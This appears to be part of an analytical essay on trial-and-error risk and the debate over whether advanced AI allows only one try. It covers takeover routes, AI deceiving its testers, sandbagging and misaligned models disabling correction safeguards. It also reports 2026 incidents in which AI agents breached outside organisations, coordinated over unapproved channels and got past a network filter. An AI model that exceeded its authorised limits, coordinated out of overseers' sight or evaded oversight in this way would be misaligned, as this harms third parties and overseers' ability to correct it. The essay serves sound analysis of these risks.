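Losses from any one event in world A are capped at a tenth of R, so no single event can ruin it. Its losses are still heavy-tailed up to that cap, so a heavy tail is not sufficient for ruin. A heavy tail is not necessary either, because world C can be ruined even though its losses take only two values. While it survives, C also looks by far the safest of the three, because its losses are small and perfectly regular. Anyone comparing yearly totals would think A more than eleven times as dangerous as C.

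A heavy tail still greatly affects the chance of ruin. If B's exponent were 2 instead of 1, its chance of ruin over a century would fall from 9.5 percent to 1 in 10 million. The lack of a cap on B's losses matters only because it allows losses above R. A cap of 2 million would make B's average loss finite but leave a 4.9 percent chance of ruin.

People may not be able to tell from the record which world they live in. If they start out thinking A and B equally likely, ten years without a loss above 100,000 should lower their probability of B only from 50 to 47.5 percent. The record would have to stay that clean for about 300 years before it had only a 5 percent chance of occurring in B, and over that time B's chance of ruin would be 26 percent.

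Collecting more of the same data is therefore a poor way to find out, and people would do better to ask what enforces the cap. If a loss can't exceed 100,000 because only 100,000 people use the system, they can check the number of users in an afternoon.

### Failure without ruin

Trial and error can fail when harm is delayed, even in a society that never comes close to ruin. Lung disease from asbestos often appears decades after exposure, so a factory could look safe throughout a worker's career. By the time such a harm is obvious, people have repeated the mistake for a generation.

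The cause of a harm can also be hard to find even when the harm is obvious. In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner in commercial service, broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers made dozens of changes to guard against fire and other suspected causes, and flights resumed in March. Two weeks after flights resumed, a second Comet broke up. Investigators then filled a cabin with water and emptied it thousands of times to imitate the pressure changes of flight, until the metal cracked from fatigue.

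Sometimes people know roughly what to fix but can't fix it in time. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 after its flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing was still working on a software change when a second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The risk of another failure before a correction is ready depends on how long the correction takes compared with the average time between failures. If a correction takes ten months and failures come at random, that risk is 4 percent when failures average one every twenty years, but another failure is almost certain when they average one a month.

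Repeated losses can also exhaust a society's reserves, even if the losses never get larger. Suppose a country with reserves of 100 loses 30 in each failure and rebuilds 10 a year, up to its original level. If failures come every three years, it can continue indefinitely. If they come every two years, the eighth failure uses up the last of its reserves, fourteen years after the first.

World A has the same weakness. Its losses average about 1.15 million per century, which is more than R. Whether that matters depends on how fully the society recovers between events.

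None of this requires a heavy tail or a catastrophe. An irreversible loss can contribute if people lose something they need for the next correction.

### Wildavsky's case for allowing error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that a society can also make itself less safe by trying to prevent every error. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he criticised what he called trial without error, the rule that nobody may try something until they know it will do no harm. Taken literally, the rule forbids nearly everything, because people learn whether most things are harmful by trying them.

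Wildavsky's more interesting argument is that a rule blocking new technology leaves existing dangers in place, such as the diseases, fires and bad roads that already kill people. Fewer trials also mean fewer errors to learn from, so a cautious society may be less skilled at coping when something goes wrong. He and the anthropologist Mary Douglas also argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to people who are less used to dealing with it. Liaw and Plaut's model supports the point about learning, since their agent learns nothing in rounds when it abstains.

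The usual reply is that Wildavsky's argument works only for errors that people survive. He wanted societies to rely mainly on resilience, meaning the ability to recover from unexpected harm and learn from it, but no one can do either after ruin.

This reply doesn't justify forbidding every technology that could conceivably cause ruin, because people also die when a useful technology is delayed. Suppose a technology would save a million lives a year, and a five-year delay would halve its chance of killing all 8 billion people. The delay would lead to 5 million deaths that the technology would have prevented. If the original chance was 1 percent, halving it saves 40 million lives on average, so waiting is better even without counting future generations. If the chance was 1 in 10,000, halving it saves only 400,000 lives on average, fewer than the delay loses, and Wildavsky's argument holds.

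The two sides can therefore agree about everything except the size of the risk and how much the delay would reduce it. Wildavsky would be right to ask what people plan to learn during those five years, because a delay without any testing would lead to just as many deaths and may reduce the risk very little.

### Collingridge on correcting late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem for anyone who plans to correct a technology after seeing its harms. A new technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, leaded petrol for cars went on sale in 1923, and the last country stopped selling it in 2021.

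Late correction can succeed, however. For half a century, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists warned in 1974 that these gases could damage the ozone layer, and a British team reported severe thinning over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed on a treaty two years later, and rich countries had ended nearly all production by 1996. It helped that substitutes were available or within reach, that relatively few companies made the gases, and that the ozone layer can slowly repair itself. If whole industries had depended on the gases and no substitute had existed, they would have been much harder to remove.

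To address this problem, Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. For example, if a correction costs $1 million in a technology's first year and twice as much each year after that, waiting until the tenth year raises the cost to $512 million. If better monitoring reveals the harm in the fifth year, correcting it then costs $16 million.

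His dilemma is about how hard a technology is to control, so it can delay learning for decades without ending it. It becomes far more serious if the harm is unrecoverable, or if people can no longer withdraw the technology, as happens once others hold copies of an AI model's weights. In those cases, a late correction is useless however much effort goes into it, so people have to learn enough beforehand from tests, theory or similar cases.

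## Whether advanced AI allows only one try

Some researchers think people will get only one try at making an extremely capable AI system safe. They would have to rely only on what they had learned from weaker systems, and a failure would leave nobody able to correct it. Others accept most of this argument but think people can learn enough beforehand.

### The argument for one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The argument has four premises:

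1. At some level of capability, AI could kill everyone if something went badly enough wrong.
2. People can safely test their methods of controlling AI only below that level.
3. Crossing that level changes the conditions in which the methods have to work.
4. If the methods then fail, nobody gets a second attempt.

In the first premise, Yudkowsky claims only that a severe enough mistake with a superintelligence would kill everyone. He accepts that people could survive some mistakes. The second premise follows from the first, because a test that could kill everyone isn't safe.

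The argument depends mostly on the third premise. An AI system that can't overpower humanity gains little by trying, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about what it would do if it could succeed. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. Someone who would steal the billion might still repay the ten dollars, because so small a sum isn't worth stealing.

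Conditions can also change without any deception. In 1993, NASA lost contact with its $813 million Mars Observer after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and chemistry very well, but no test on Earth could reproduce eleven months of weightlessness.

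The fourth premise describes ruin, and an obvious answer is to build in a way to correct mistakes later. Yudkowsky uses the Viking 1 lander to show how this can fail. Viking 1 worked on Mars for six years, and its engineers had designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive the commands that would have undone the change, and nobody ever regained contact. This safeguard could only correct mistakes that left the antenna working.

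Plans to correct AI after the fact have the same limit. For early systems with roughly human abilities, Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* gives top priority to safeguards that would let a company change course after building or deploying a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend. A misaligned model that disabled those safeguards would leave its developers unable to correct it, just as the faulty update left Viking's engineers unable to fix their mistake.

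"One try" applies to the whole project, not to each step. A new shoe company can make many bad shoes before it makes a good one, but it usually gets only one chance to succeed before its money runs out. Similarly, developers could run thousands of experiments and still get only one attempt to survive superintelligence.

The argument doesn't depend on a heavy tail or an instant takeover. Yudkowsky points out that the German army took days to cross the Ardennes in 1940, one battalion after another. France had expected the crossing to take long enough for its troops to get into position. It could see the invasion happening but had no time to rebuild its defences.

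Having only one try doesn't make failure likely, either. A commenter under the essay notes that Germany also had only one try at that invasion, and succeeded. The danger depends on how hard the task is and how well people can practise for it.

### What makes a try critical

People often summarise this argument by saying that alignment has to work on the "first critical try". In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith shows that almost anything can count as one. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water can't learn from the mistake if the water contains a deadly poison. Taking the sip is still no cause for alarm, because poisoned bottles are so rare. Carlsmith also notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in safer situations that are similar enough.

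Carlsmith therefore concentrates on the first point at which AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. He calls this ability a decisive strategic advantage. People are safe before that point because AI can't take over, but afterwards they are safe only if it doesn't choose to, and they may not notice when the change happens. He distinguishes four forms of this advantage.

| Who could take over | What would have to happen | How people might prevent it |
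|---|---|---|
| One AI system alone | That system tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system |
| Several systems together | They coordinate and all try | Rely less on AI to restrain other AI, and stop the systems from coordinating |
| Several systems acting separately within a short time | Many seek power at about the same time, perhaps during a war | Very hard to prevent, since the systems don't need to communicate |
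| Several systems acting separately over a long time | Many seek power, one after another | Notice and correct each case before the next |

The last row leaves room for ordinary trial and error, while the first three leave little or none. The second row is especially difficult because the obvious protection against one powerful AI system is another. If only AI can detect attacks by AI, the attacking and defending systems together may have enough power to take over. Carlsmith thinks people should try never to let any single system become that powerful, but he expects that some group of systems eventually will if development continues.

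Yudkowsky regards rival AI systems as one more safeguard that would have to work the first time. He expects superintelligent systems to make deals with one another instead of protecting people.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, separates "first" from "critical" in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay. A try is critical if failure would be unacceptable, and first to the extent that it differs from everything people have tried before. Realistic tests make a try less of a first, while monitoring and backup systems make it less critical.

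Kokotajlo also expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help build the next. If two independent tries each have a one-in-three chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 56 percent.

Launching a misaligned superintelligence is a critical try because the launch itself could prevent any further attempts. This differs from a deadline, such as an asteroid arriving in ten years, where a failed attempt at deflection may leave time for another.

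### How much carries over from weaker systems

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can still learn about it from earlier experiments and failures. For example, researchers can deliberately create small versions of an alignment failure, such as a model that deceives its developers, and see which methods detect it. Christiano says Yudkowsky often confuses having only one critical try with being unable to learn beforehand.

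Yudkowsky rejects the accusation. A commenter under *Irretrievability* recalls that Yudkowsky had already written, in the 2022 list of dangers Christiano was replying to, that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. But the commenter thinks Christiano was exaggerating only mildly, because the rest of the list is so negative about the value of that information.

Christiano thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the institutional problem far harder but affects the scientific one much less.

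He thinks earlier lessons will help for two main reasons. Developers keep training AI as it gradually becomes more capable, so no method has to work across one enormous jump. AI should also be able to speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

Christiano may have become less confident that the transition will be slow. A commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that Christiano put the chance of a slow transition at 40 percent in a recent conversation. He defines a transition as slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year.

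Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, makes a similar argument in a 2026 comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He argues that each level of AI capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, so there will be critical tries. But that chance depends a great deal on what people have already done with weaker systems, which they can study and use for research and to strengthen the world's defences. How much this helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks expects a limited number of such rounds, ending either in catastrophe or in a handover to AI systems that can manage the rest.

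Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives another reply in the comments under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak's discussion of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Shlegeris agrees that a world in which mistakes can kill everyone differs from one in which they can't, but says the two "might be similar in the relevant respects", just as a machine that works in America usually works in Australia too. He thinks Yudkowsky's argument is too abstract to show that the risk of failure is high in this case.

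Yudkowsky answers that the change from today's AI to superintelligence must be much greater than that from a NASA test chamber to space. He adds that NASA understood space far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI model. Both points are good reasons for pessimism, but they don't determine how likely failure is. By his own account, carefully engineered space probes succeed more often than not.

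The remaining disagreement is about how far lessons from weaker systems carry over, and Marks calls it quantitative. More testing may not resolve it. Suppose a safety method has worked on n generations of AI in a row. If the next generation is more of the same, a standard rule of thumb puts the method's chance of failure at 1/(n + 2). But suppose there is also a chance q that the next generation differs in some way that matters, in which case the method fails 80 percent of the time. The total chance of failure is then

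(1 − q)/(n + 2) + 0.8q.

| Chance of a difference that matters, q | Chance of failure after 20 successes | Chance of failure after 200 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 8 percent | 4 percent |
| 30 percent | 27 percent | 24 percent |

Ten times as many successes roughly halve the risk if q is 5 percent but make little difference if q is 30 percent. Yudkowsky would presumably put q close to 100 percent, so no number of successes with weak systems would reassure him.

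To lower q, people need to know why a method works. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, might reveal this. However, an online supplement to the book, quoted under Barak's review, argues that researchers would still need a theory of how AI minds change as they improve in order to apply what they learn from one model to a far more capable one, and that nobody can fully test such a theory in advance. People also can't ask a mentor, because nobody has handled a superintelligence before.

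### Whether smaller failures come first

Barak accepts that AI may become powerful and widespread enough to cause extinction if many systems turn malicious at once. But he doubts that people would reach that point without seeing serious failures first.

The book's supplement compares testing AI to making a colleague called Bob the mock dictator of a town before making him the real dictator of a country. Bob might behave well in the town because the townspeople can still remove him. Barak replies that there would be many generations of Bobs, who would start as interns, become managers and perhaps govern actual towns. All of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. He therefore expects failures to grow in size. If people ignored those failures, he writes, they would have had "many shots and missed them all".

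In the same discussion, Yudkowsky answers that however slowly AI improves, there still comes a time when a failure kills the people who would observe it, and they have to rely on what they learned while they could still observe failures.

The danger from AI failures can grow gradually in two ways. Failures may get larger, from a deleted file to a breached company to a national emergency. Or the probability of one enormous failure may rise without any failures of intermediate size.

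The danger from advanced AI could grow smoothly with or without warning. Suppose the worst AI failure costs $1 million in the first year and ten times as much in each later year. By the sixth year it costs $100 billion, but people have had five earlier failures to learn from. Now suppose the only serious failure is one that kills everyone, and its yearly chance starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every year. People then have a 94 percent chance of getting through the first six years without a serious failure to warn them. If they do, they have a 39 percent chance of dying in the next three years.

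Whether advanced AI allows only one try depends partly on how patient a misaligned system would be. One commenter under Barak's review suggests that a system with only a 10 percent chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected a more powerful AI to come later. A failed attempt would be a useful warning. But a system that expected its successors to share its goals would have a reason to wait. Barak thinks such patience is unlikely, because a model would have to want a takeover above all else, identify with later models and stay hidden across model generations.

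The warning could also be a near miss, such as a company catching an AI system that was secretly copying itself to outside computers. But warnings only help if people respond well to them. If a company retrains its model after each failure until the tests no longer detect a problem, the measured failure rate will fall whether the model has become trustworthy or just better at passing the tests. Barak admits that people might explain failures away.

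They may also have less time to respond than he assumed. He cites a trend, measured by the research organisation METR, in which the length of tasks AI can complete roughly quadruples every year. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for one version of this measure, or a sevenfold increase every year.

### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the outcome of AI will ever depend on a single try. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They also argue that a system's power depends on what people let it control, however intelligent it is. They expect companies to demand reliable performance on minor tasks before trusting AI with important ones.

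Like Wildavsky, they therefore recommend relying on resilience rather than restricting advanced AI to a few trusted developers. For example, a good email filter can stop a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it. They think restrictions would be hard to enforce and would make everyone depend on the same few models.

This is good advice for recoverable harms of any size. It is also useful to people who fear something worse, because stronger defences raise the recovery threshold R. But resilience can't help after ruin, so Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on AI never gaining enough power to cause it. They are therefore disputing Yudkowsky's first premise. They acknowledge that defending against ordinary AI risks can increase the danger from superintelligence, and vice versa.

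Requiring AI to prove itself on minor tasks also assumes that lessons from those tasks carry over to major ones, as in Yudkowsky's example of the two loans. Slow adoption gives little protection against a system that causes harm before any customer adopts it, as happened several times in 2026.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly got past the limits their developers had set. The dates below come from Fortune, Anadolu Agency, the Press Trust of India and OpenAI's technical report on the first incident.

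| Incident | When it happened | When people found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible |
| Anthropic models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July |
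| An OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI reported it by 25 September |

The damage was recoverable. Hugging Face stayed in business, and The Next Web reports that by early September Nvidia had confirmed it was buying the company for $12.93 billion. In the Anthropic cases, malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

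METR independently investigated the July attack and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test scored them, which is much narrower than seeking power. Even so, the agents coordinated through a channel that OpenAI had not approved, and Carlsmith's second kind of takeover would require such coordination.

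Detection was slow. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended, and by then the victim had already made it public. Anthropic disclosed its earliest breaches at least three months after they happened. An agent trying to do as much damage as possible could have used that time.

Both companies then made substantial changes. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

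Similar failures still recurred. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident, which may have happened before the changes. OpenAI's September incident came ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models use tools. According to Reuters, it also shelved a model that was planned for release in October and had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

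The correction loop therefore worked, though poorly. People noticed the failures, investigated them and were still able to make changes, but OpenAI's first round of changes didn't prevent another escape.

There is also some evidence that newer models can be worse. The Next Web reports on simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model could attack targets outside its assigned task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unrequested attack of this kind in 6.3 percent of runs. A pre-release version of the later GPT-6 Astra, with its protective filters off, did so in 29.2 percent. The figures count only completed attacks, so the higher rate could reflect greater skill more than greater willingness.

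The incidents are weak evidence for either Barak's side or Yudkowsky's, because both would have expected recoverable incidents at this stage. Suppose someone undecided about whether lessons carry over well thinks such incidents have a 90 percent chance of happening if they carry over well and an 80 percent chance if they carry over badly. Seeing the incidents should raise this person's confidence that lessons carry over well from 50 to 53 percent. Barak's side can fairly say that dangerous behaviour became visible while it was still recoverable, and Yudkowsky's side can say that the companies noticed late and that their corrections didn't hold.

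People can study only the incidents they survive, and today's agents may be unlike the ones Yudkowsky fears. A commenter on Barak's review who sides with Yudkowsky agrees that current AI systems reveal their misbehaviour in foolish ways, but expects that a superintelligence would not.

Developers could collect better evidence by recording whether each correction that worked on one model also works, unchanged, on the next. If most corrections failed after a single generation, it would be hard to trust any of them to work on a superintelligence. A long run of successes would be encouraging, but the first model capable of a takeover might still be different.

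### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before training of the most capable AI models continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use under particular conditions. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion on one of them, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988.

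The proposal would shift the main effort from correcting problems afterwards to showing beforehand that a system is safe. A developer would have to stop until it could explain why continuing was safe. A check before release would have come too late for the July attack, which happened during a test, and for the September incident, which happened during training.

The simplest safety case is that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Developers can check this by asking the model to attempt the necessary steps, provided it doesn't deliberately underperform. Once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the case has to rest on outside safeguards or on the model's motives. Motives are much harder to test, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over.

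Testing can also support only modest claims. After 3,000 independent tests without a failure, developers can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in a million, they would need about 3 million such tests. Both results apply only to conditions like those tested.

Developers can't test a model before training it, so they have to predict its behaviour from smaller or earlier models. This again depends on how far lessons from one model carry over to the next. Developers could make each prediction easier by pausing several times during training to test the unfinished model and update their safety case. But one of those stages might still produce the first model able to take over, and the developers might not know which.

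The people who write a safety case can also make ordinary mistakes. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway after decades of flying. AI developers could easily make the same assumption after a long series of models without a disaster.

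Developers who honestly try to write a safety case may find that no convincing one exists. Yudkowsky thinks this would happen now, because good engineers know which projects are beyond their ability and would refuse to build a superintelligence with current methods. If he is right, requiring a safety case would protect people only if someone had the authority to reject a weak one and stop the training.
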